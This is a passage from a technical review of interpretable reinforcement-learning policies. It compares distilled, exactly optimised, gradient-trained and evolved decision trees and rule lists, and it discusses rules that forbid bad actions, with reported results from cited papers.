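That gap reflects the tools of 2018. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) covers newer programs, such as α,β-CROWN, that check networks directly, though it finds that guarantees become harder to obtain as policies grow. Trees remain useful where several networks interact. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the policies of drones that coordinate by exchanging messages.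 Their trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of cases, up from 78.2% before the researchers designed 50 features by hand. The trees satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including a collision probability of 0.3% against a limit of 1%. The proofs rely partly on a statistical model of how neighbouring drones behave, and extending them to the original networks relies on simulations, which came within 0.6 percentage points. Each drone's tree was small enough to verify but, with about 1,800 questions, far too large to read.

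Later results also cast doubt on whether VIPER's weights make trees smaller. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) compared trees trained with and without the weights on the standard version of Atari Pong, rather than the custom version Bastani and colleagues had used. At equal size, the two kinds of tree performed about the same on average. Kohler and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including inaccurate Q-values and their use of richer questions in the trees, so the weights may still help when the Q-values are good and the questions are simple.

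### Why the trees come out too large

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. The cart-pole tree grew far larger than the task requires. The mountain-car tree stopped growing on its own, but it had up to 340 leaves. It averaged −102, compared with −119.5 for the two-leaf velocity rule, so more than 300 extra leaves may have saved only about 17 steps.

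One cause is that CART is fitted to reproduce the teacher's actions, not its return, so it can add a split to copy any quirk of the network. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) notes that a small tree wastes its limited capacity this way, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that even VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. CART also adds splits that don't change the action. It may split a group that is 90% "left" into one that is 99% "left" and one that is 70% "left" because this lowers the impurity, even though both leaves then push left.

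The form of the questions a tree asks also affects its size. Suppose a paddle should move up whenever the ball is higher than the paddle, and both heights range from 0 to 100. A tree that asks about one height at a time needs 20 leaves to be wrong only when the heights differ by less than 5, because it has to cut one height into ten strips and set a threshold for the other in each. A tree that can ask whether ball height minus paddle height is above 0 needs only two leaves. The 2024 method of Kohler and colleagues therefore lets the tree ask about the difference between any two features. On Atari games, trees without these differences never came close to the teacher. With them, 64-node trees matched or beat the teacher in six of eight games, but trees of this size still failed to control two walking and hopping robots.

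Finally, the teacher may choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, and a tree that copies these choices has to memorise them. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) gives an example from a fruit-picking game, where a policy calculated exactly, rather than learned by a network, produced a tree with 15 layers. Neither better questions in the tree nor freedom to choose among equally good actions would have shrunk it alone. With both, a search found a small tree within a minute, and its rule is to pick whichever fruit has the most left.

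### Cutting branches back

Ringer and Tokic shrink a distilled tree after the fact, on the assumption that the agent seldom needs the branches it seldom visits. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Run the tree and count how often the agent passes through each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes, and merge neighbouring leaves that now give the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
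4. Keep the cut if the return is high enough. Otherwise undo it, halve the batch and try each half separately.
5. Repeat until no further cut passes, giving nodes that failed earlier a second chance near the end.

The return test is essential because visit counts alone would remove the wrong branches. In the cart-pole example above, the branch for a falling pole handles 1% of states and would be among the first to go. With R₀ for the original tree's return and R for that of the previous tree, the lowest acceptable return is

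min( max(R − δ|R₀|, R₀ − (1 − φ)|R₀|), R₀ − δ|R₀| ).

The tolerance δ limits the loss from one cut, and φ sets a floor for the whole process. The outer minimum prevents one lucky score from raising the threshold for later cuts. For example, if R₀ = 236.5, δ = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, each cut may lower the score by up to 47.3 points from the previous tree's. These losses can add up over several cuts, but no tree may score below 118.3.

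Pruning cannot recover performance already lost in distillation. On half-cheetah, the network's return was 8,898, while a tree with up to 1,024 leaves reached only 5,023, or 56% of that. On a walking robot, the tree kept 46% of the network's return. Trees lost little on most of the simpler tasks, and in the version of LunarLander with four discrete actions, the tree scored 233 against the network's 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted.

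The paper includes part of the pruning record for the continuous version of LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft by setting its engines' thrust. The network's average return was 262, above the 200 that counts as solving the task.

| Leaves | Mean return | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
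| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves would fit on a page, and it scores higher than the tree with 126. Removing branches can help if they were overfitted, or if an earlier cut had made them harmful. But the spread is large. If it is a standard deviation and each mean came from 100 episodes, the 38-point gap between the trees with 32 and 31 leaves would be only about two standard errors. Picking the best of many noisy scores also favours trees that scored well by chance. In their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues reran each selected policy on 100 new episodes to guard against this, and the 32-leaf tree needs the same check before anyone relies on its score of 206.4.

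The return test also misses dangers that are too rare to appear in the test episodes. Kundu's repaired mountain-car network failed in one episode out of 1,024, and a pruning run with a few hundred episodes would probably have accepted a cut with that effect. A reader can use the record of accepted cuts to see which branch was removed at each step and judge whether it covered an emergency. On most tasks, this pruning procedure did better than limiting the tree's depth or removing splits in nearly uniform groups.

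### Continuous actions

When the action is a force of any size, a tree with a fixed action in each leaf can produce only as many different forces as it has leaves. ORCAID, the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, puts a linear formula in each leaf. It first records the states the teacher visits, groups them into clusters and samples new states around the cluster centres, so that the most visited states do not dominate. It then grows a tree that splits on weighted sums of features, and rates each candidate split by how well one linear formula on each side reproduces the teacher's actions. Afterwards it drops features that hardly matter and merges neighbouring regions that can share a formula. A DAgger loop repeats the process on states that the tree visits when it acts as the policy.

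For the mountain car, this reduced a tree of depth 3 to two rules that performed as well as the network. One sets the force to 0.8 × position + 0.4, and the other to 0.6 × position − 0.5 × velocity − 0.9, with position and velocity rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Across nine tasks, ORCAID generally kept at least as much of the teacher's return as three rival methods, with fewer parameters. Ordinary trees sometimes kept less than 75%. On half-cheetah, a rule learner called Cubist scored slightly but not significantly higher than ORCAID, with a larger model. ORCAID is slower than an ordinary tree, taking about 30 minutes on half-cheetah compared with 15 seconds.

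The rules can also expose weaknesses in the teacher network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored some of them, for example by turning a rule for leaning left into one for leaning right, and let the mirrored rules override the network. For the swimming robot, 61% of attempts led to an improvement, and the best raised the return by 4.2%. For half-cheetah, the figures were 14% and 2.9%.

ORCAID adds detail wherever the copy is inaccurate, even if the inaccuracy doesn't reduce the return. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) instead uses the teacher's Q-values to decide where to add detail. The method starts with one linear policy for all states, looks for states where the student's action has a low Q-value, and adds new linear policies there. The agent uses the policy whose centre is nearest to the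 current state. However, a Q-value can also be low because the situation is bad whatever the agent does, and an extra policy then adds length without improving the return.

### Distilling from advantages

The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse it is than what the teacher would normally do. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) train a student to choose high-advantage actions and penalize it for departing from the teacher's action probabilities. Their student is a linear policy, not a tree. Unlike DAgger and VIPER, the method works from a fixed set of recorded episodes, which must include Q-values, so the student gets no corrections in states that only it would visit.

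Dispoto and colleagues tested adding the advantage to behaviour cloning on a pole-balancing task with 100 numbered actions, many of which produced the same force. Behaviour cloning counts the choice of an equivalent action as an error, whereas the advantage shows that the choice does not reduce the return. Adding the advantage gave a higher mean return and a smaller spread than cloning alone. On a mountain car task with 50 actions, where small errors matter little, cloning alone was sufficient. The mountain car student is less readable than "linear" suggests, because it has two weights and a constant for each of the 50 actions, or 150 numbers in total.

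Dispoto and colleagues got their clearest readable result from a trading task. The teacher was a set of large tree ensembles that used many market features, such as prices, volumes and the time. The student's weights came to depend mainly on two of these features, and the researchers summarised its policy in one line: buy if the volume of the best buy offers exceeds that of the best sell offers, and sell short if it is smaller. The rule makes sense because strong demand tends to push the price up. It was profitable in a simulation that left out transaction costs, which a trader following it at every step would have to pay.

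## Can a small decision tree or rule set be learned directly from reward?

A small tree distilled from a teacher can use up its few leaves copying the teacher in states the tree will never reach. The alternative is to search for the small tree with the highest return, even if it doesn't resemble the teacher.

Daniël Vos and Sicco Verwer compared the two approaches in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*. In one task, frozen lake, an agent must cross a 12-by-12 grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, a small tree distilled with VIPER, which weights states by how much a mistake there could reduce return, scored 0.19, while a tree optimised directly for return scored 0.68.

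*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* shows why with a smaller maze. A robot looks for the exit, and each move has a 10% chance of going astray. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average, but writing it as a tree requires four levels of questions. The best two-level tree takes 13.3 steps. It steers clear of a staircase-shaped passage in one corner, so bad actions inside that passage do little harm. A program that only copies the 12.8-step policy cannot find this tree, because the tree represents a different policy.

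Copying a teacher's policy can fail even when a tiny tree would be perfect. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) shows this on a grid of four cells with the goal at the bottom right. A tree with one question solves it by going right from the left column and down from the right column. Every action is equally good at the goal, and a teacher that breaks ties by the order of its action list tends to go left there. Its policy then contains three different actions, but a tree with one question has only two leaves. The student tree may keep "left" and lose "down", which would leave an agent in the top right cell moving back and forth forever. When the teacher broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the perfect tree.

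### Solving for the best tree exactly

The method of Vos and Verwer, OMDT, starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a complete list of the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities of a task. Its central quantity is the state-action frequency x(s, a), the expected number of times that the agent will be in state s and take action a, with each visit discounted by γ per step. The return is then a plain weighted sum,

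return = Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the average reward for taking a in s.

The frequencies have to be consistent with one another, because an agent can leave a state only as often as it enters it. For every state s, the flow constraint is

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) · x(s′, a),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a) is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s, and the second sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a. If an agent always starts in A and moves on to B, with γ = 0.9, then A has a frequency of 1 and B gets 0.9 from that move. Adding up the constraints for all states shows that the frequencies always total 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

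Up to this point the problem is an ordinary linear program, which a computer solves quickly, but its solution can be any policy at all. OMDT therefore adds variables that can only be 0 or 1. They record which feature and threshold each question uses, which leaf each state ends at, and which action each leaf names. A constraint such as

x(s, a) ≤ u(s, a) / (1 − γ)

ties the two halves together, where u(s, a) is 1 if state s ends at a leaf that names action a, and 0 otherwise. The agent can then take only the actions that the tree prescribes.

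This formulation removes the waste described above. A state the tree's policy never reaches has zero frequency for every action, so it adds nothing to the return, and the tree can assign it whichever action saves a question.

On the 12-by-12 lake there are 22 useful questions about the row or column, so a full tree of depth 3, with 7 questions and 8 leaves, can be filled in 22⁷ × 4⁸ ways, or about 160 trillion. A mixed-integer solver, a general program for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, avoids checking them all. It first allows fractions, so that a state may go half left and half right, and computes an upper bound on the return of any real tree. Then it fixes variables to 0 or 1 step by step and recomputes the bound for each case. If the bound for a case is below the return of the best tree so far, the solver skips every tree in that case. Once the highest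 remaining bound equals the return of the best tree, the solver has proved that tree optimal.

In Vos and Verwer's tests on 13 tasks, trees of depth 3 came close to the best possible return on 8, and the solver proved 7 trees optimal within two hours. In one case the tree had 7 questions, while an exact copy of the optimal policy needed 68. Distillation methods cannot prove a tree optimal. When a tree with such a proof scores poorly, the cause is the size limit rather than the search, so only a larger tree or better features can improve the score.

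OMDT only works if someone writes down the whole MDP. Its solver also needs variables for every state, and the largest of the 13 tasks, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, had 2,424 states. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) reports that OMDT took hours to overtake VIPER on that game.

### Larger models

Two methods from 2025 keep the full model but search it differently. The deductive synthesis of Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues splits the work between a model checker, which calculates the best policy for an MDP, and the logic solver Z3. The search starts with the set of all trees of a given depth and proceeds as follows:

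1. The model checker finds the best policy that uses, in each state, an action that at least one tree in the set would take there. No single tree may be able to express this policy, so its return is a ceiling for the set.
2. If the ceiling is no higher than the return of the best tree so far, the search discards the whole set.
3. Otherwise Z3 checks whether one tree in the set expresses the policy exactly. If so, that tree becomes the best so far.
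4. If not, Z3 names a handful of decisions that no tree in the set can combine, often only two. The search uses this conflict to divide the set in two, and repeats the steps on each half.

The program searches depths 0, 1, 2 and so on, using a good tree at one depth as a hint for the next. The team compared it with OMDT on 21 models at eight depths, with 20 minutes for each run. The two performed about equally on the ten smaller models, though OMDT found slightly better trees for two of them, including the frozen lake. On the eleven larger models, which had up to 10,000 states, OMDT never found a better tree at any depth. On three of these, deductive synthesis came within 1% of the optimum, while OMDT barely improved on a tree with no questions. Most runs hit the time limit, so the trees usually have not been proven optimal.

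The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. For one model with a million states, the search returned a tree with no questions, which always picks the same action and is optimal. For the same model, dtControl, a tool that copies a precomputed optimal policy, produced a tree of 393,000 questions. The single-action tree relies on a convention that the agent picks at random among the available actions when the chosen one is unavailable. A reader therefore needs a separate list of the actions available in each state to know what the agent will do.

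Other models need deep trees. For a maze whose good policies need more than eight levels, the best tree found scored 0.76, though it was 25 times smaller than dtControl's. Andriushchenko and colleagues handle such cases by starting from a large tree and re-optimising one branch at a time with the rest fixed. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, this cut a tree from 236 questions to 22 in half an hour while losing less than 1% of the optimal return. For another protocol, with 23,000 states, an hour of re-optimising only cut the tree from 841 questions to 452.

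SPOT, the method of Xiong and colleagues, gets its speed by breaking the link between states. It evaluates the current tree, holds the resulting Q-values fixed, and looks for the tree that maximises

Σ Φ(s) · Q(s, action that the new tree takes in s),

where Φ(s) is how often the current tree visits state s, discounted as before. It then evaluates the new tree and starts again. With the Q-values fixed, each state's contribution depends only on the leaf where it ends, so many processors can work in parallel and the search has to branch only on the tree's own variables. A ceiling is easy to compute too, by letting every state choose its favourite leaf.

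Each round finds the best tree for the old Q-values, but these change once the tree does. Xiong and colleagues prove that the rounds lead to an optimal policy if a tree of the permitted size can express one. That condition fails in exactly the cases where the size limit forces a compromise. Their results for trees of depth 3, after an hour of computing, are mixed:

| Task | States | OMDT | SPOT alone | SPOT started from an OMDT tree |
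|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger hunting an antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
| Shared network channel (csma_2_2) | 1,038 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 |
| FireWire data bus | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
| Wireless network (wlan1) | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Shared network channel (csma_2_4) | 7,958 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.0001 |

The FireWire result is an advance. The paper also lists a 506% gain for the smaller shared channel, but the values before and after are both close to zero. On its own, SPOT did worse than OMDT on four of the nine tasks, possibly because the experiments set Φ(s) to 1 for every state. This treats states that the tree never visits the same as those it visits constantly, a waste that direct optimisation was meant to avoid.

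The tiger's tree covers all 625 states with eight rules, but even a policy this short is easy to over-interpret. In open areas, the printed rule chooses between moving up and down by testing whether the tiger's own height is at most 0.4, and it doesn't use the antelope's height. Taken literally, this sends the tiger towards the middle rows wherever the antelope is. Xiong and colleagues explain the same choice differently, saying that the tiger moves up when it is below its prey and down when it is above. Heading for the middle may be a good way to hunt on a 5-by-5 board, since the middle is close to everything, but it isn't the strategy they describe.

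### Paying for each question

Most tasks come as a simulator rather than a table of probabilities. In 2021, Nicholay Topin and colleagues proposed learning a tree from a simulator with ordinary reinforcement learning by adding the tree's questions to the task as actions. They called the enlarged task an iterative bounding MDP.

In the four-cell grid, x and y both run from 0 to 2. At the start of each decision, the agent knows only these two ranges. It can ask "is x at most 1?", which leaves the robot where it is but narrows the range of x to 0–1 or 1–2. It can then ask another question or move, and moving resets both ranges to 0–2. A policy that maps every pair of ranges to either a question or a move is a decision tree, with the full ranges as the root, each question as a node and each move as a leaf.

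The reward for asking a question, ζ, controls how complex the best tree is. In this grid, an action taken at the goal earns 1 and an action taken anywhere else earns 0. Asking a question uses up a step that could have earned 1, so it reduces the agent's total reward even when ζ is small and positive. When ζ is between 0 and 1, the best policy is the tree with one question. When ζ is below 0, it is a tree with no questions, and when ζ is above 1, the best policy is to ask questions forever.

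Training has to hide the state from the policy, because an agent that could see x and y would have no reason to ask about them. Kohler and colleagues point out that this makes the task a partially observable MDP. The policy also must not remember earlier steps or choose at random, since the same node of a tree always contains the same question. Finding the best policy under these restrictions is NP-hard, even when all the probabilities are known.

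The grid also shows why learning by trial and error is hard. An agent in the top right cell should go down, but with the full ranges it can't tell that cell from the other three, so it has to ask about its position first. The value of asking is an average over the cells where the agent might be, and how likely each cell is depends on what the agent does elsewhere. When Q-learning corrects one entry in its table, it can therefore make others wrong. A policy that chooses randomly between "right" and "down" also reaches the goal eventually, and for some values of ζ it beats every deterministic tree.

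Kohler and colleagues ran Q-learning and related algorithms on this grid with many settings and a million steps per run. Q-learning found the one-question tree 3% of the time. When it had access to the state, it found an optimal policy 50% of the time. Most failed runs ended with a tree that repeats one action. Asymmetric versions, which use the hidden state to calculate their learning targets but not to choose actions, did somewhat better.

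A control experiment supports the diagnosis. If the next state doesn't depend on the agent's action, as when the agent classifies unrelated examples, the hidden-state problem can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP. On such a task with four examples, the same algorithms reliably found the best tree. Neural networks add further difficulties. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) reports that deep reinforcement learning could not consistently find a tree of depth 2 that classifies 16 points perfectly, and attributes much of the failure to the networks' approximation errors.

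The cart-pole results are disputed. Topin and colleagues reported that their trees did about as well as distilled ones. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the experiment, the distilled trees did better, but the team had to guess how the original work had limited tree depth. Kohler and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to overcome the partial observability and should either imitate a teacher or train trees whose shape is fixed in advance. Their experiments cover only very small problems, but direct learning failed even on a problem with four cells, which gives little reason to expect it to succeed on larger ones.

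### Gradients through yes-or-no questions

Neural networks learn by gradients. The training program works out how a slight change to each weight would affect the return, then adjusts all the weights slightly to increase it. A decision tree has no such gradient because its actions change abruptly. If the threshold in a question moves from 0.50 to 0.51, most states still reach the same leaf and get the same action, while a few switch to a different one.

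*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) made it possible to update an entire tree by gradients. Such trees are soft, meaning that a question may weigh several features together and send a state 55% to one side and 45% to the other, so that the action blends the leaves on both sides. To make the tree readable, the engineer hardens it after training, so that each question keeps one feature and sends each state entirely one way. Where the split was 55 to 45, hardening discards nearly half of what determined the action.

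SYMPOL, from Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, keeps the tree hard throughout. A question about feature j with threshold τ computes

answer = round(σ(sⱼ − τ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the feature is 0.52 and the threshold is 0.50, σ gives 0.505, which rounds to 1, or "yes", and the agent acts on that answer. The gradient calculation ignores the rounding and uses the slope of σ, which is about 0.25 here. If "no" would have led to a better action, training gradually raises the threshold until it passes 0.52 and the answer changes. The program chooses the feature for each question in the same way. This "straight-through" gradient is only an approximation, since the true slope is zero almost everywhere, but the agent always earns its reward using the same tree that people will read.

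SYMPOL trains a tree policy with the help of a critic, a neural network that estimates how good each state is. The critic doesn't have to be readable because the agent doesn't need it after training. Training a tree is less stable than training a neural network, because changing the question at the top of the tree changes which states reach the branches below. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more and more experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount, and average each update over larger batches. Training for a million steps still takes less than 30 seconds.

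Their results on five control tasks, averaged over five training runs with five test episodes each, show what hardening costs:

| Task | Soft tree | The same, hardened | Distilled tree, depth 8 | SYMPOL | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 128 | 476 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −77 | −205 | −75 | −80 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −124 | −221 | −150 | −57 | 241 |
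| Mountain car, adjustable force | −4 | −10 | 96 | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −854 | −323 | −191 |

SYMPOL's trees have about 50 nodes on average, counting questions and leaves, while the distilled trees of depth 8 have about 290. For the mountain car, SYMPOL rediscovered the velocity rule. Its tree uses position mainly to decide how hard to push, which saves fuel.

These results involve "no information loss" only in the narrow sense that the tree people read is the same one that was trained. The tree can still perform much worse than a network, and on LunarLander it falls far short of solving the task. Ringer and Tokic's larger distilled trees did solve LunarLander, so the task is not too hard for trees in general. Gradient training only improves the current tree in small steps, so unlike OMDT, it can't show whether a poor result comes from the size limit or the search.

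Trees did best where the features are categories. In a grid world where the agent has to pass a strip of lava through a gap, SYMPOL averaged 0.953, the network 0.760 and the distilled tree 0.799. Marton and colleagues also read one of their grid-world trees and found that it contained no test for the goal. The goal was always in the same corner during training, so the tree had learned only to follow the wall and avoid the lava. As one would predict from the tree, the agent got stuck once the goal or the lava moved. A new tree trained with random positions included a test for the goal and solved the varied versions.

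*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies For Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) describes a gradient method called DTPO. It uses the gradient to set the targets for a regression tree, then fits the tree with standard heuristics, which choose the question at each node.

### Evolved lists and sums of rules

Evolutionary search can learn rules without a gradient or a model. BASIL, the system from Shahnazari and colleagues that produced the mountain-car list above, keeps a collection of rule lists, changes them at random, runs each one in the simulator and retains the good ones. It caps the number of rules and penalises complexity in the score. It also stores lists that differ in behaviour or structure, so that one early success doesn't displace all the others. The team tested it on cart-pole, the mountain car and acrobot.

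Two faults of the mountain-car list, its probably lucky score and its useless lines, come from the approach itself. Evolution learns only from total scores, and averaging out the luck takes many steps. Even 5 episodes of 200 steps for each of 10,000 candidates add up to ten million steps, ten times as many as SYMPOL had. Useless lines survive because they don't lower the return, so only the complexity penalty selects against them. A simple check for lines that no state can reach, like the one SYMPOL uses to prune its trees, would remove some of them.

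Weighted rules are easier to train than lists because the weights have ordinary gradients. In a rule ensemble, every rule that matches the state adds its weight to an action's score, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. A neural critic can guide the training, as it does for a single tree. Rule ensembles tend to perform well because many crude rules can combine to make fine distinctions.

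Such a sum is probably no longer readable. Each rule is short, but a reader can't tell from "if velocity > 0, add 3 to push right" what the car will do, since other rules may add 4 to push left. Marton and colleagues leave ensembles out of their comparison, arguing that policies made of hundreds of trees lack interpretability, though they suggest that a small forest might be a reasonable compromise.

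The weights matter as much as the number of rules. Suppose three rules have weights of 4, 2 and 1. Whenever the first rule matches, it decides the action, because the other two add up to only 3. If it doesn't match, the second rule decides whenever it matches. The sum therefore behaves like an ordered decision list, which a person can read from the top, stopping at the first match. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the two weaker rules can together outweigh the strongest, so the reader has to consider combinations. Three rules have at most 8 combinations of matching and not matching, but 20 rules have up to about a million.

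A sum of rules also stays manageable if each rule mentions only one feature. For each action, the rules about velocity add up to one curve and the rules about position add up to another, so a policy with 200 rules and two features fits on a page of charts. Rules that mix features lose this advantage. An ensemble whose weights decide the outcome, like the NUDGE policy for opening chests, is closer to a linear policy than to a list of instructions, and a reader should judge it as a linear policy.

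### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Largest task in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|
| OMDT | Full model | 2,424 states |
| SPOT | Full model | 7,958 states |
| Deductive synthesis | Full model | About 1 million states from scratch, 1.5 million when shrinking an existing tree |
| Paying for questions | Simulator | Cart-pole (4 features), but unreliable on a grid of 4 cells |
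| SYMPOL | Simulator | LunarLander (8 features), without solving it |
| BASIL | Simulator | Acrobot (6 features) |

The two kinds of size in the last column are hard to compare, because a simulator with continuous features has no fixed number of states. To use OMDT on cart-pole, an engineer would have to divide each feature into steps and estimate the transition probabilities between the resulting cells. Ten steps for each of the four features give 10,000 cells, more than SPOT has handled. LunarLander has six continuous features and two yes-or-no ones, so ten steps per continuous feature give 4 million cells, and that is probably still too coarse a division for learning to land.

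Exact methods are the obvious choice for network protocols, stock control or board games, at least for a tree of three or four levels. They need a full model, which is realistic there because people wrote the rules and can list them. For robots and most other physical systems, only a simulator is available, and distillation remains the main alternative to direct training. SYMPOL beat distilled trees of similar size on most of the control tasks, but nobody has yet shown that direct training works for the walking robots on which distilled trees perform poorly.

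Some of the best results came from combining the approaches. SPOT made its large gain on FireWire only when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. Deductive synthesis could shrink the tree for the 1.5-million-state protocol only because dtControl had first copied an optimal policy into a tree. A copied tree that is too large to read can therefore be the starting point for a search that evaluates every cut by its effect on the return. Ringer and Tokic's pruning also evaluates cuts this way, using a simulator, but it can only delete or merge branches, while deductive synthesis can also replace a branch with new questions.

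## Can rules say which actions to avoid as well as which to take?

A decision tree assigns one action to every state, which is often more than a reader needs and more than the data can support. In many states, several actions are about equally good and only one is a mistake. A rule against that action can then be shorter and safer to rely on than a rule for choosing the best one.

### A grid with one pit

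Suppose an agent moves up, down, left or right on a 5-by-5 grid. The goal is in the top right corner and there is a pit in the middle. In 13 of the other 23 cells, moving up and moving right both begin a shortest route to the goal. Along the top and right edges, and in the cells just left of the pit and just below it, only one of the two does. So 2¹³ = 8,192 policies always take a shortest route, and training produces one of them largely by chance.

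Three prohibitions describe all 8,192 policies at once:

- Don't go left or down.
- Don't walk into a wall.
- Don't step into the pit.

Any remaining action lies on a shortest route. A person could also write a short rule for which action to take, such as "go up if you are just left of the pit or in the right-hand column, and otherwise go right". But this is only one of the 8,192 policies, so it would differ from a typical good network in six or seven cells where the network's action is also correct.

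Unlike "don't go left or down", the pit rule also stays true if somebody moves the goal. But the pit rule alone doesn't lead the agent to the goal. If four actions are equally likely to be right, naming the right one gives a reader 2 bits of information, while ruling one out gives only about 0.4. Prohibitions can also leave the agent with no permitted action. This would happen in the cell to the left of the first pit if there were a second pit directly above that cell.

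### Rules that accept several good actions

Rule learners can accept more than one action as correct when actions are nearly tied. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) adapted CN2, an older program that learns an ordered list of rules one at a time. For each state, they keep every action that the network gives at least 90% of the most probable action's probability. If the network gives "up" 0.48 and "right" 0.46, both count as correct.

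In the pit grid, if the training data contain one randomly chosen best action per cell, the rule "go right unless you are in the right-hand column" looks correct in about 61% of the cells it covers. If the data contain all the best actions, the rule is correct in 18 of 19 cells, or 95%. It fails only in the cell just left of the pit, where it sends the agent into the pit.

Coppens and colleagues ran into the same problem on a 20-by-20 grid with some muddy cells. Ordinary CN2 divided the grid into several sectors, while their version needed only two rules: go right to the edge, then go up. Those rules did not account for the mud. A second stage compares the rules with the network during play, collects the states where they disagree, and learns more detailed rules from them. This restored the best possible return but increased the number of rules from two to seven, with the extra rules mainly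 steering the agent around the mud.

In a Mario game, the first stage produced ten rules, seven of them for jumping. The ninth, a jump rule, has no effect because the default after it is also to jump. The list emphasised jumping so much that Mario, who has to move right to finish, did badly. After refinement, the rules scored about as well as the network over 50 episodes, but one of the new rules had seven conditions, four of them about what a square does not contain.

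*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further for tasks with a full model. The program starts from a policy that lists several optimal actions per state, and checks the finished tree against the model. In one example, a robot crosses a slope with obstacles and has a 10% chance of sliding south at each move. A tree that copied one optimal policy exactly needed 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant decisions reduced the tree to 21 nodes without any loss. Allowing the chance of success to fall by at most 0.001 reduced it to five nodes, which amount to "go up to the top edge, right to the side, then down".

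A policy can also recommend a set of good actions and leave the final choice to a person. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) learn sets of nearly equivalent treatments, so that a clinician can choose among them based on side effects or the patient's wishes.

### When the data show only what is bad

In medicine, another reason to learn prohibitions is that they can be easier to support with evidence. Proving that a treatment is the best requires knowing how all the alternatives would have turned out, and hospitals can't try them all on patients, but evidence that a treatment is dangerous can come from its own outcomes alone. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) use this difference in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* to look for dead ends, states from which the patient will die whatever anyone does.

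Their reward is −1 for a death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The Q-value of a treatment, assuming the best possible care afterwards, is then minus the lowest achievable probability of death. They limit how often a policy π may choose treatment a in state s:

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a).

The policy may choose a treatment with a Q-value of −0.8 at most 20% of the time, and may never choose one with a Q-value of −1. In intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Fatemi and colleagues found that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. This figure comes from learned estimates rather than a trial, so it is better evidence for reviewing a treatment than for banning it. Networks also tend to overestimate Q-values, which here makes treatments look safer than they are, so the method raises fewer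 false alarms but misses more of the dangerous treatments.

### A poor description can be a good instruction

In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) used Boolean rules, which combine simple conditions with "and" and "or", to summarise the behaviour of a network that crosses a 5-by-5 grid with lava. The conditions describe the contents of the six squares in front of the agent. The agent can only go forward or turn, so "turn if there is lava ahead" means the same as "don't walk into lava". The network's behaviour matched this rule 99% of the time.

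The rule "turn if there is a wall ahead" matched the network's behavior only 58% of the time. In some failed episodes the agent got stuck until time ran out, and a few of these could account for many of the mismatches. The rule describes the network poorly but is still a sound instruction, since pushing against a wall achieves nothing. McCarthy and colleagues suggested feeding such rules back to the agent as guardrails, but did not test this.

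### Mining avoidance rules from Q-values

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, did test it. Their system, LEGIBLE, extracts both kinds of rule from a trained network, extends them by symmetry and enforces them. The extraction works as follows:

1. Run the agent for 600 episodes and record every state and action. Divide each numerical feature into ten intervals.
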